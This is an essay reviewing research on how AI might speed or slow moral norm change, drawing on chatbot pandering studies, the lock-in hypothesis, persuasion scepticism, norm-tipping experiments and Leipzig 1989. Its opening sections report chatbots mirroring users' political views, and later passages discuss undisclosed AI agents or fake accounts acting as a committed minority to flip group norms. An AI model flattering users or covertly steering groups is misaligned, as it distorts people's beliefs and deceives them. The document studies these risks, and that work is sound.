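In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested how far chatbots adapt to the person they are talking to. They had a language model play five political characters, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, each in three tones. The characters argued with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines without stating their ideology. According to the abstract, the chatbots moved towards the character's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations.

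When asked afterwards whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 US election, ChatGPT gave a plain no to the most conservative character about 60 to 70 per cent of the time, and to centrist and liberal ones over 85 per cent of the time. Its answers on whether vaccines do more harm than good hardly varied. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that chatbots adapt where a question leaves room to hedge. If so, they may adapt more on moral questions than on vaccine safety, because moral questions leave a lot of room to hedge.

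The characters were clearer and more consistent than real users, so Bisbee and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit. They also examined 7,674 political conversations in WildChat, a public archive of real exchanges with ChatGPT. They scored each side's vocabulary from −1 (liberal terms such as "undocumented worker") to +1 (conservative terms such as "illegal immigrant"). A one-point difference in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point difference in ChatGPT's. When they compared each user's conversations only with that user's other conversations, the figure rose to 0.42.

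That last result fits the slowdown forecast less well than it first appears to. If a chatbot's language changes as soon as the user's does, its learning rate is very high, and by the lag formula it exerts almost no pull towards the past. To anchor users to their past views, a chatbot needs a memory of them that goes out of date, and some products have one. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study in which models became most agreeable when they had condensed what they knew about a user into a profile. MIT News reported that users in the study said the models inferred their politics correctly about half the time, so some profiles might pull people towards views they never held.

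A chatbot with no memory could still slow change by sparing people disagreement. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* reports a survey of over 2,000 people in 70 countries, in which AI conversations were nearly three times less likely than social platforms to make users doubt their beliefs. These results are self-reported. Tomašev and colleagues model something similar in an extension where the assistant filters what the user learns about the world. If half of that learning reflects M instead of E, the lag in the running example rises from 0.3 to 0.8, a much bigger effect than the assistant's direct pull.

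Chatbots do more than reflect their users' views, though. A *Financial Times* analysis, as summarised by the Ukrainian site Hvylya, found that talking to chatbots moved hardline partisans on both sides away from the extremes, even when the chatbot knew the user's leanings.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Tomašev's users each have their own anchor, whereas Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, consider a single AI that everyone shares. Developers train it on what people believe, and people then treat its answers as an independent opinion. When the AI repeats their own beliefs back to them, they count those beliefs a second time and become too confident, and the next round of training picks up that confidence.

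In the formal version, N − 1 people and one AI estimate an unknown quantity and keep receiving fresh but noisy evidence about it. Let a be the weight the AI gives each person's belief and h the weight each person gives the AI's. If (N − 1)ah is at most 1, everyone converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the group converges on a false answer with growing confidence. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 in each direction are enough for this to happen. With a million, weights just over 0.001 are enough, although Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each voice less weight in larger groups. Like models of information cascades, the result assumes that there is a true answer.

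They then had 100 simulated people, all played by the same small language model, start from opinions posted on a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consult an "authority" that could see all their beliefs. On each of four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale. On one topic, the average rose from about 0.5, near the middle, to about 0.9. The stagnation in the paper's subtitle came after a large swing, so what looks like a slowing of moral change could also be the last stage of a sudden shift. Real people may be harder to sway than copies of one model instructed to consult an expert.

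Their evidence from real use is weaker. In WildChat, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downwards at all three dates when a new GPT version replaced an old one. Over the whole year, though, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When Qiu and colleagues followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary. Bisbee and colleagues add that WildChat attracted technically minded people who had sought out an unrestricted chatbot, and what such people type is a rough guide to what they believe.

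### Slower in private, faster in public

The basic version of the model by Tomašev and colleagues cannot produce a cascade under any settings. People in it have no thresholds and respond to one another in proportion, so a small nudge has a small effect. If everyone faces the same E, people's pulls on one another cancel out, and the group's average follows the same path however sociable its members are. In Granovetter's example, swapping one person in a hundred made the difference between a riot and a lone window-breaker, but the same swap would have little effect in this model. The model therefore shows how assistants might delay gradual change, but it gives no reason to think that sudden change is unlikely.

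The model also has no gap between private and public preferences, because everyone's contacts see their real values. Other models include this gap. In *An Influence Network Model to Study Discrepancies in Expressed and Private Opinions* (2018), each person has a private and an expressed opinion, which influence each other but can differ permanently. *The evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (2024) reviews models in which people start to misjudge one another's opinions once the pressure to conform passes a threshold. In a population where private and expressed opinions differ, AI could slow private change and still speed up public change.

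In Kuran's example societies, further private persuasion lowered the tipping point only from 20 to 15 per cent, which suggests that assistants that prevented such persuasion would offer little protection against sudden change. AI tools that polish people's posts would affect the opinions people express in public. When Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated such edits on real social networks, average opinion eventually shifted by up to 8.9 times the bias the AI first introduced. If edited posts pushed apparent opposition past the tipping point, many of those who joined would be voicing a view that their own assistants were still discouraging them from adopting.

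Mirroring could speed up public change more directly by lowering thresholds. Bisbee and colleagues judged that between 66 and 99 per cent of conversations, depending on the character and the tone, encouraged the user at least implicitly to act on their views. Someone who has long silently disliked a custom doesn't need persuading, and an assistant that agrees and suggests speaking up might be enough to make them do it. But the conversation is private, so it creates no common knowledge.

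Encouragement brings out views people already held, so what they say in public comes closer to what they think. Edited posts can instead make public opinion shift further than private opinion, as happened late in the revolutions Kuran described.

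## The view that persuasion rarely moves norms

Both forecasts assume that AI can change what people think, or at least what they say in public. Many researchers who study elections, advertising and misinformation doubt that it will do much of either. Their doubt is based on a long record of expensive attempts at persuasion that changed very little.

### How little campaigns achieve

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on American campaigns' mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising, and found that the average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. They then ran nine experiments with a national canvassing organisation, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact about tenfold, and the average effect was again zero. Rival campaigns can't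 have cancelled out the effect, because the experiments chose individual voters at random to receive the message, and opponents had no way of replying only to those voters.

When campaigns contacted voters many months before an election and researchers measured the effect immediately, people often seemed persuaded. The effect faded before election day, and the same tactics used close to the vote usually had no effect even at first. Kalla and Broockman argue that by then voters have heard the arguments they care to remember and know from the candidate's party which side is theirs.

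If that explanation is right, it also limits how far the finding applies to moral norms. In primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to follow, campaigns had meaningful effects. A new moral question, such as whether it is wrong to farm octopuses, may be more like a ballot measure than a presidential race. People also vote in secret, so the experiments come closer to measuring private preferences than public ones. And because the experiments treat each voter separately, they would miss a change that spread from the few people a message moved to the people they knew.

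Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, gather similar results from other fields. In one experiment they cite, about 1.7 million persuadable American voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect. Companies that spend 1 per cent more on advertising typically sell about 0.1 per cent more. Fact-checks reliably correct false beliefs but hardly change how people feel about a candidate or how they plan to vote. A meta-analysis covering 40 countries and more than 194,000 participants found that people were good at spotting false news and tended to err by doubting true news rather than believing false news.

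### Why sceptics expect little from AI

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) applied this reasoning to generative AI in *Misinformation reloaded?*. They argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. The internet already holds far more of it than people read, and most of the reading is done by a small group who look for it. They also argued that people see far more reliable content than misinformation, so for misinformation to overtake it, AI would have to increase misinformation's appeal 20 to 100 times more than it increases the appeal of reliable content. Their evidence came mostly from wealthy democracies, and they said the effects might be larger elsewhere.

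This argument works better against fake news articles than against the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe. A swarm can join conversations people are already having, so it doesn't have to attract them to a dubious website.

Simon and Altay revisited the subject in 2025 and concluded that the predicted effects on the 2024 elections had not appeared, and that politicians willing to lie had mattered more than AI. By then they accepted that conversations with language models could change people's opinions on subjects from climate change to conspiracy theories. They doubted that this would carry over to everyday life, because the experiments had paid people to have the conversations. AI systems have since become more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations, so the sceptics' case now depends more on whether people will listen to AI than on how persuasive it is.

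The objection that persuasion costs too much is also becoming weaker. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports two survey experiments that put the cost of persuasion by chatbot at $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for equally persuasive traditional methods. The traditional methods were still easier to scale up.

The political scientists Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) restate the sceptical position in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*. They expect most people to keep consuming little political news, and public opinion to remain hard to change durably and at scale. They think AI will matter more by making monitoring and content production easier for governments and groups that lacked the capacity, and by letting states build their preferred narratives into the technology. Easier monitoring could help an unpopular norm survive even if AI never persuaded anyone,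 because closer surveillance makes people warier of speaking out.

### What brings norms down

When a norm collapses quickly, sceptics usually credit an event, a law, personal contact or generational change, and all four feature in accounts of the rise in support for same-sex marriage. Simon and Altay point out that public health campaigns do little to stop people smoking compared with raising the price of cigarettes. A new law can also change what people see others doing, even if it doesn't change anyone's mind.

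Kuran's own cases fit this view better than one might expect from a theorist of opinion. On 23 February 1917, people were queuing in the streets of Petrograd because of rumours of a food shortage. An industrial complex had locked out 20,000 workers, hundreds of off-duty soldiers were looking for a distraction, and women were leaving their factories early to march for Women's Day. The regiments that normally protected the Tsar were at the front, and their replacements were raw recruits who shared the civilians' mood. The crowd brought down the dynasty within four days, and no one in the story seems to have just been won over by a new argument. Shortly before the Iranian revolution, the Shah gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians brought before military tribunals, partly to avoid seeming to yield to American pressure over human rights. Kuran thinks this helped the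 opposition grow by making it easier for people to see how widely others shared their hatred of the government.

On this view, a cascade mostly reveals opinions people already held, and it can free them from a norm few wanted, no matter who or what set it off.

Iran also shows that such a cascade may be evidence that people reject the old norm, but not that they want the new one. The people who marched against the Shah included clerics, Westernised intellectuals, industrialists, communists, and women with and without the chador. They all opposed him, but many of them had a great deal to lose from the theocracy that followed.

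The relief may not last, either. In Mounk's interview, *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, Kuran gives the example of Turkey, where decades of state control over Islam built up hidden resentment that helped bring Recep Tayyip Erdoğan to power. Erdoğan's government then became repressive too, which gave the other side reason to keep quiet, and Kuran says religiosity has since fallen sharply.

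Persuasion plays a part in Kuran's account. He credits Khomeini with convincing Iranians from almost every walk of life that they would be better off under an Islamic regime. He also thinks leaders matter partly because they change private preferences over many years. Mounk offers a case with no obvious triggering event. For much of the pandemic, mainstream American journalists dismissed the idea that COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory as a crank theory. Then *New York* magazine published a long article taking it seriously, and within weeks other major outlets did the same. The evidence had been building for some time, but Mounk could see no reason why the change came when it did. This suggests that a public signal from a respected source can sometimes set off the kind of change that sceptics of persuasion attribute to events, at least within a small profession whose members watch one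 another closely.

### Explaining after the fact

Cascade theories have trouble predicting which norms will fall and when. According to Kuran, nobody knows what trigger will be enough, because nobody knows how many people are waiting to act or how many others each of them needs to see act first. He told Mounk that tens of people in Tunisia had set fire to themselves before the street vendor Mohamed Bouazizi did so and started the Arab Spring. Bouazizi's case was caught on video, and enough Tunisians could identify with it. Kuran accepts that poverty, inequality and repression create discontent, but many countries have all three and no revolution.

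After a revolution, hindsight makes it look more predictable than it was, because the strikes and grievances that pointed towards it stand out and the evidence against it fades. Kuran notes that Marxist historians of 1917 emphasised earlier strikes but tended to overlook that strikes were rarer in the last decade of Tsarist rule than in the decade before. Others blamed the Iranian revolution on disappointment after oil revenues fell, though the economic shocks of the 1970s also hurt many people in Turkey, Brazil and India, which had no revolution. Participants also claim to have turned against the old regime earlier than they did. In experiments, people who know how something turned out overestimate how foreseeable it was, and training reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

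Announcing even an accurate forecast could change the outcome. A warning that a society is close to revolution could start one, or prompt the government to prevent it. Kuran hoped in 1989 that better surveys would make it possible to track a society's potential for sudden change, but he didn't want to sound too optimistic. His record since then shows the difficulty. After the 2016 US election he raised the possibility that a cascade would move American opinion sharply to the right, partly because people would reveal views they had hidden. Mounk told him that this clearly hadn't happened.

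Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, a blog post he described as "amateur rumination", criticised the way commentators applied these models to the Arab Spring. The popular account was that the regimes had survived because people didn't know what others thought, and that social media made it easy to find out. Slee objected that this assumes, without showing, that missing information was the obstacle. A model of a network of individuals makes connections between people look decisive from the start, because it has no easy way to represent organisations, symbols, identity or the slow work of building trust.

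Slee's more basic objection is to the idea of preference falsification itself, arguing that observers can diagnose it only after an uprising. The idea also makes it easy for writers to read their own opinions into other people's silence. Slee thought Kuran did this when he described American support for affirmative action as largely a veneer over private misgivings. An AI developer who is sure the public secretly agrees with them could make the same mistake.

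Slee's objection holds for most historical cases, where the evidence of hidden views comes from memoirs written when it was safe, and even useful, to have been a secret opponent. It is weaker where researchers can compare what people say anonymously with what they say under their own names, because they can see the gap before any change happens.

He also doubted that people join large protests because there is safety in numbers. Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered in it, and some protesters seek out a violent response. He suggested that people may join big protests because they matter more. But each person's choice would still depend on how many others had joined, so there would still be a threshold, though for a different reason. Safety in numbers is also a more reasonable assumption for most moral norms, because the usual penalty for breaking them is disapproval,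 which is easier to bear in company.

In *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, the sociologist Kurzman (2011) argues that explaining a revolution by certain causes implies that anyone who had recognised those causes at the time would have expected something like it. But Kurzman found that people in Iran acted largely on their best guesses about what others were about to do, and that these guesses could change quickly and unpredictably. If so, even a perfect survey of everyone's thresholds might be out of date within a week.

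The difficulty of predicting cascades weakens the claim that AI will set one off, but it doesn't show that AI won't. In Kuran's examples, the potential for sudden change grew while nobody dissented openly. The absence of visible effects in 2024 is therefore what one would expect whether AI can't move the public or the public was quietly becoming easier to tip.

### What would change a sceptic's mind

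By the sceptics' own reasoning, their case would be weaker if people chose to talk to AI systems about contested questions, and trusted the answers, without a researcher paying them to do so. Simon and Altay cite a 2024 survey in which 27 per cent of people trusted generative AI for political news and 7 per cent used it for this, and they expect trust to grow as the systems become more accurate.

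A large effect that lasted for months while people also heard the other side would matter more, since campaign effects tend not to last under those conditions. Such an effect is most likely to appear in long relationships with AI. *Risks from AI persuasion* accepts that short exchanges with strangers rarely change people much, but argues that friends and partners probably have far more influence and that persuaders lack time with each person. An AI companion could spend that time with someone without being unusually persuasive. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier set this possibility aside as speculative, but two years later Simon and Altay listed it among the six main arguments for worry.

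For norms in particular, the strongest evidence would be a change in public behavior that followed an AI-driven change in the perceived norm, in a place where no new law or dramatic event could explain it. This would be especially strong if researchers had measured hidden opinion beforehand and predicted where the change would happen.

### Where the three views part

The forecast of AI-driven cascades, the forecast of slower change and the sceptics' view differ on five points:

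- Thresholds are essential to the cascade forecast, which needs enough people to be nearly ready to act. The basic slowdown model leaves them out, and sceptics doubt that anyone can measure them in time to be useful.
- Hidden opinion may be common or rare. Where it is common, AI might only have to make people feel safe enough to speak. Where it is rare, AI would first have to change private views, which is the step sceptics think hardest.
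- Public signals can come from a court ruling, a filmed event or a thousand invented accounts. The cascade forecast depends on people responding to the invented accounts much as they would to real ones.
- The reach of AI depends on attention and trust. The slowdown forecast assumes that people rely heavily on their assistants, and sceptics think most people will give AI too little of either for it to change their moral views.
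- Durability separates a lasting change of norm from a passing effect. Campaign effects faded within months, but a norm that has tipped can sustain itself once people start to punish those who resist. A shift started by AI might do either.

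## How large a minority must be to flip a norm

Because nobody can look up the thresholds of a whole country, experimenters build small societies and count how many people it takes to change a norm in them. The best-known attempt is the 2018 experiment that Schroeder and colleagues cite for the last step of their cascade.

### The naming game

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired people at random and showed both partners the same picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. If the names matched, both earned 10 cents. If not, both lost 10 cents, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Players saw only their partner's answer and did not know how large their group was. Every group soon settled on one name.

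Then a committed minority of players, acting on the researchers' instructions, all began typing a different name, such as "Mary", and kept to it until the end. Nobody could tell these confederates from ordinary participants. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, on average only 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name at the end. In groups with 25 to 27 per cent confederates, between 72 and 100 per cent were. In one pair of equally large groups, the new name caught on only in the group with one more confederate.

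The largest minority that failed to flip the norm was 21 per cent of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent. This suggests that the tipping point for this game lies between those figures, though ten groups is a small sample.

Centola and colleagues explain the jump with a model in which people remember the names their last M partners used and say whichever came up most often. A memory of about 12 rounds fitted the players best and correctly predicted 80 per cent of their choices. A short calculation shows how this produces a tipping point. Let C be the committed share and x the chance that a random partner uses the new name. Let q(x) be the chance that the new name was the commoner one among someone's last 12 partners, with a coin toss settling ties. Committed players always use the new name and the rest use it with probability q(x), so

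x = C + (1 − C)·q(x).

When C is 0.25, only the confederates use the new name at first, so x is also 0.25. An ordinary player then has a 1.4 per cent chance of having met the new name at least seven times in 12 rounds, and a 4 per cent chance of a tie at six. The few players who switch as a result raise x, which makes others more likely to switch. If C is below about 24.2 per cent, this growth stops before more than about a tenth of the ordinary players have switched. Above that, it continues until everyone has switched. Centola and colleagues found the same 24.2 per cent threshold by simulating populations of 1,000 to 100,000.

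The size of the minority needed depends heavily on how much people remember. In the simulations, a little over 10 per cent is enough if people consider only their last four partners, but it takes about 40 per cent if they consider their last hundred. The higher figure may be the better guide for moral customs that people have watched others keep all their lives.

The threshold also depends on how people choose. A 2011 simulation by Xie and colleagues put the tipping point at 10 per cent. Its simulated people say a name picked at random from those they have heard. Centola's model is the same except that people try to match their partners, which makes them harder to convert. Centola's experiment did not fit the 10 per cent figure. Centola and colleagues do not expect 25 per cent to be a universal value.

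### When going first is expensive

Players in the naming game had no reason to prefer one name to another. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied a norm that had become bad for everyone. They divided 1,020 students into 54 societies, most of them with 20 members. In each round, randomly paired students chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and blue became the norm. Then people's rewards switched to favour green, one person at a time, until everyone would have earned more if the whole society had switched. Anyone whose partner chose a different colour paid a penalty that rose with the number of people choosing that colour, so the first to leave blue paid the most. Everyone knew how fast preferences were changing, which ruled out pluralistic ignorance as a reason for sticking with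 blue.

In their model, someone who now prefers green switches once the share of others choosing green reaches

f = 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)b/p,

where b is the benefit of choosing the preferred colour, p is the maximum penalty, and γ is the number of rounds by which the person thinks their own move will speed up the change. People with γ = 0 don't expect to influence anyone, and the society tips when even they want to switch. If b is 14 per cent of p, that happens at 43 per cent. If b is 40 per cent of p, it happens at 30.

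A society can reach its tipping point only if enough people are willing to move before then. With the values of γ that Andreoni and colleagues fitted to their data, about 55 per cent of those who prefer green would go first when the tipping point is 30 per cent. When it is 43 per cent, only about 1 per cent would, so in a society of 20 usually nobody would go first. The model therefore predicts change when the tipping point is below about 35 per cent and almost none when it is much above that.

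| Condition | Tipping point | Societies that changed, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 |
| Members set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 |
| Poll of members' preferences | 43% | 5 |
| Information on what other societies preferred | 43% | 4 |
| Smaller society | 43% | 3 |
| Reward for the earliest adopters of the winning colour | 43% | 3 |
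| Instant information on everyone's choices | 43% | 1 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 societies in the first four rows. It also did well on societies that Andreoni and colleagues had left out when fitting it, and on all the groups in Centola's experiment.

Members who set the penalty themselves set it too high for the group to escape the old norm. They raised it as the game went on, especially after losing money because a partner had chosen the other colour. Andreoni and colleagues think these members wanted to avoid the costs of the transition. A harmful norm can therefore survive even when everyone would gain from dropping it and knows that the others would too, partly because people punish those who try to start the change.

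The last five rows have the same tipping point as the baseline, so the differences come from what people expected of one another, the size of the society and the reward. The poll and the information on other societies gave people little information they could not have worked out from the public pace of change, but probably helped by making the wish for change common knowledge. Instant information about behaviour mostly showed that others were still choosing blue, and people made fewer attempts to start a change than in the baseline. The people who went first tended to be more tolerant of risk and less inclined to conform, and most of them would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue.

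### Identity and divided populations

Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022), in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, tested options that mean something to people outside the laboratory, whereas colours and invented names mean little. Around the 2020 US election they put about 800 Americans into groups of 12, each all Democrats or all Republicans. As in the naming game, players earned money by matching a random partner. Once a group had a norm, the experimenters changed the payoffs for about half its members, who then earned more from the other option whatever their partners did.

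In groups that chose between the symbols @ and #, the new option spread well beyond the members with new payoffs, and the additional change averaged 69 per cent of the possible maximum. Other groups chose between pictures of a triumphant Biden and a triumphant Trump. Although the pictures had no effect on earnings, the new option did not detectably spread beyond the members with new payoffs. These groups stayed divided until the game ended, and lost money as a result. Players with more polarised feelings were less likely to switch.

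The intervention reached twice the share of people that had been enough to flip the norm in the naming game. But this was a severe test, because switching meant choosing a picture of the other party's candidate in victory. A new moral question that neither party has claimed might behave more like the naming game, which used neutral symbols. Ehret and colleagues also give a real example of identity hardening a norm. In the 1950s a council of male leaders in Kenya's Meru District banned female genital cutting, but many people saw the leaders as puppets of the colonisers, and the ban seems to have strengthened commitment to the practice.

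People within one group also differ in how ready they are to change. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr modelled such groups in 2020 and found that campaigners may do better to target people with moderate thresholds than the most eager. They also found that when people associate mainly with others like themselves, a very large intervention can spread less well. Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues summarise these results in *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* (2025), a review of research on tipping.

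Moral and political opinions may be divided in a way that leaves little room for a cascade. Everall and colleagues reproduce a survey in which 4,086 Americans stated the smallest share of others who would have to support affirmative action before they would. The answers clustered at the two extremes, with many people supporting or opposing it whatever others did. Suppose a third of a population always supports a change, a third never does, and the thresholds of the rest are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. When a share r supports the change, the share willing to support it is F(r) = 1/3 + r/3, so support settles at 50 per cent. If campaigners turn one more person in a hundred from a firm opponent into a firm supporter, support rises by 1.5 points, which is some amplification but not a tipping point.

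Everall and colleagues reviewed studies of tipping points and found an average of 24 per cent in models and 27 per cent in empirical work, with a range from 10 to 43 per cent. These averages give only limited support to Centola's figure, because Everall and colleagues counted a case as tipping only if a minority grew into a majority. A norm that shifted only after two thirds of people had changed could not raise the average.

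### Australia's social media ban

Australian teenagers may have a norm of that sort. A law that took effect in December 2025, the first of its kind, bars children under 16 from having accounts on ten large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Companies risk penalties of up to A$49.5 million if they don't take reasonable steps to keep these children out, but the children face no penalty. Most of the teenagers find the ban easy to get around, so whether they obey it depends a good deal on what their friends do.

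In *Why Bans Fail*, Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 507 teenagers in March and April 2026. Among 14- and 15-year-olds, 64 per cent had used a banned platform in the past week, compared with 87 per cent of 16- to 18-year-olds, who are outside the ban. They estimated that 27 per cent of the younger group were complying, assuming that without the ban both groups would have used the platforms at the same rate. In a second survey, banned teenagers said on average that 68 per cent of their peers would have to comply before they did so themselves. They guessed that 30 per cent were complying, which was close to the estimate, so correcting their perception of the norm would not have helped.

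Bursztyn and colleagues then applied Granovetter's method to the teenagers' answers. For each level of compliance, they calculated the share of teenagers whose stated threshold it would meet. The two figures were equal only at about 15 per cent, so they predicted in April that compliance was more likely to fall than to rise. In the revised version of the paper, *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (2026), they report that compliance had fallen to about 5 per cent two months later.

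This partly answers the sceptics' complaint that nobody can measure thresholds in time to be useful. The researchers measured them first, and compliance then fell as they had predicted, but further than their estimate of 15 per cent. Forecasting that a weakly supported change will fade is still easier than forecasting when an established norm will collapse. The thresholds also came from answers to a hypothetical question, and the compliance figure depends on the comparison with older teenagers.

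Who complied mattered as well as how many people did. In the April paper, 44 per cent of respondents said teenagers who obeyed the ban were less popular than those who did not, and 5 per cent said they were more popular. Bursztyn and colleagues contrast this with smoking, where connected groups of friends quit together and the remaining smokers became less central in their social networks. Centola's players were anonymous, so they could not associate a name with popular people.

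Other measures show a modest effect after three months. Account ownership among children fell from 52 to 42 per cent, according to a study by Australia's internet regulator reported in FBC News' *Most Australian teens still on social media* (2026). In a separate survey of 408 adolescents described in Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia's Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily*, daily use among 14- and 15-year-olds fell from 78 to 69 per cent. Meta said in December 2026 that it had barred about 1.5 million under-16 accounts on Facebook and Instagram since the law took effect, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). Stricter enforcement by companies might raise compliance without changing what teenagers expect of one another.

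### From names to morals

A player who tried "Mary" and failed to match lost 10 cents, whereas someone who breaks a moral norm can lose friends, work or a place in a congregation, and may have to give up a belief that is part of who they are. The other players also had no way to punish anyone, while people in moral disputes can single out and punish whoever broke the rule. Andreoni's societies suggest that people may do so even when they would gain from the change.

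Centola's confederates also risked nothing by holding out, and nobody knew that they had a cause. Real campaigners suffer for their persistence, and other people can dismiss them as activists. Fake accounts resemble the confederates more than most human campaigners do, and so do AI agents placed in groups with people, as long as nobody recognises them. To make up a quarter of a group, an operator needs one fake member for every three real ones. Ten would be enough in an online group with 30 real parents, if the parents' norm were as easy to change as the name in Centola's experiment.

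The size of the minority needed depends partly on what the other members already want. In simulations by Centola and colleagues, a committed minority of under 10 per cent could succeed when matching on the new name was worth twice as much to players as matching on the old one. When the old name was worth twice as much, a minority could still win but had to be larger. A moral norm that most people privately dislike could therefore fall to a much smaller group than one they believe in, even if the two looked equally secure.

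## How often people hide what they think

The kind of cascade Kuran described can happen only when many people are hiding their views, so the chance of sudden moral change depends partly on how often that is the case. Kuran published his model in April 1989. By the end of that year, East Germans had overturned a government that almost everyone had expected to last.

### Leipzig, autumn 1989

In June 1953 half a million East Germans took part in a revolt, which the government put down by force. For the next 36 years mass demonstrations were unheard of, according to Lohmann's *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997).

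The marches that ended this quiet grew out of Monday prayers for peace at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig. On 4 September 1989 around 1,200 people gathered there with banners, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* (the SED was the ruling party). A week later the police arrested 120 people outside the church, and many activists went to prison for several months. On 25 September about 5,000 people marched along the city's ring road, and the police, apparently surprised, did not intervene, according to *September 25, 1989* by Runde Ecke Leipzig, a local museum.

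On 2 October 1989, up to 20,000 people came to the demonstration in Leipzig. Police with helmets, batons and dogs were more brutal than at any earlier gathering, according to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 2, 1989*. The authorities prepared for violence again the following Monday, 9 October, and a secret order from East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, about dealing with "riots" was still in force. About 70,000 people marched anyway, and local leaders held back, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig (October 9, 1989)*. At least 100,000 came on 16 October. Estimates for 23 October range from more than 100,000, in the Los Angeles Times' *E. Germans Hold Big Protests*, to 250,000, in German History in Documents and Images' *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)*. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, and the Berlin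 Wall fell three days later.

The crowd quadrupled in one week and more than tripled in the next, as one would expect if many people were waiting for others to go first. It helped that the marches were weekly, so everyone in Leipzig knew where and when the next one would start. One protester quoted in Dale's *Who were 'the people'?* remembered walking into the crowd alone and shouting the marchers' slogan. "I saw police but felt no fear," the protester said. In his essay on 1989, Kuran argued that East Europeans had hidden their hostility to communist rule so well that they misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed.

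*The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (Lohmann, 1994) follows 42 Monday demonstrations in five cycles between 1989 and 1991, and argues that they made public some of what people had not known about how bad the regime was. Opinion polls might have done something similar, but Lohmann thinks they had a negligible effect because most people were unaware of the results. She argues that the regime could not survive once the information was out, and that the marches slowly died away because they had less and less to reveal. The decline is only weak evidence for this explanation, because crowds also go home when they have won. Lohmann calls the process an informational cascade, but it works almost the opposite way from the 1992 model, in which people's choices soon stop revealing anything about what they know.

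A small model in Lohmann's 1997 article shows how little silence reveals about what people want. Ten people would all prefer a new regime, and it takes at least three of them to bring it about. Joining the revolt costs each person something between 0 and 1, on a scale where the new regime is worth 1, and each knows only their own cost. It is worth joining if the chance of being the deciding third person is greater than that cost. If each of the other nine joins with probability c, the chance that exactly two of them do is 36c²(1 − c)⁷. Because costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is also the probability that the tenth person joins, so everyone's expectations are consistent only when

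c = 36c²(1 − c)⁷.

This holds at c = 0, about 0.04 and about 0.28. If everyone expects nobody to join, nobody does. If everyone expects the highest rate, the regime falls about 57 per cent of the time. The ten people want the same thing in both cases. Lohmann concedes that it is hard to explain crowds of hundreds of thousands with models of this type, because one more marcher hardly matters in a crowd that size.

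### What else brought the regime down

Hidden opposition and growing crowds can't be the whole explanation, because half a million people revolted in 1953 and lost. By 1989, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was recommending reform, and Lohmann cites research suggesting that the change in Soviet policy made protesting in East Germany less risky. Local leaders' restraint on 9 October reduced the risk further.

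Tens of thousands of East Germans also left through Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia that summer, which prompted more of those who stayed to protest openly. An estimated 45,000 fled to West Germany in the four weeks before 10 October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *70,000 Join Protests in E. Germany*. Neighbours and workmates could hardly miss these departures, which showed what the people leaving thought of the country. In Kuran's terms, Soviet policy lowered people's thresholds and the exodus raised the share of others they believed to be discontented.

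Protest also needed somewhere to start, and East German churches gave dissidents a place to meet. This supports Slee's criticism that models of individuals watching one another leave out organisations. An article in the Berliner Zeitung (2025) describes a study that traces how protest spread between Leipzig and the most remote parts of the country.

People learn more from a crowd when they know little about what others think. *Information Cascades and the Iranian Protests* (2009), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, suggested that Lohmann's account would fit Iran in 2009 less well than East Germany. Iran had some reformist newspapers and a less restricted civil society, so Iranians already had some idea of what others thought.

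Evidence of what East Germans privately thought is harder to interpret if researchers collected it after the protests. At the end of 1990, the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and two colleagues surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents, and a large percentage said they had believed that taking part in the protests would make a difference. Opp's team concluded that protesters had overestimated their influence. Lohmann objected that by then everyone knew the protests had worked, and people might have answered differently if they had failed. Opp replied that researchers can still learn more about the protesters from survey answers than from a formal model with unrealistic assumptions. Experimenters can avoid the problem by measuring opinion before behaviour changes.

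### Working wives in Saudi Arabia

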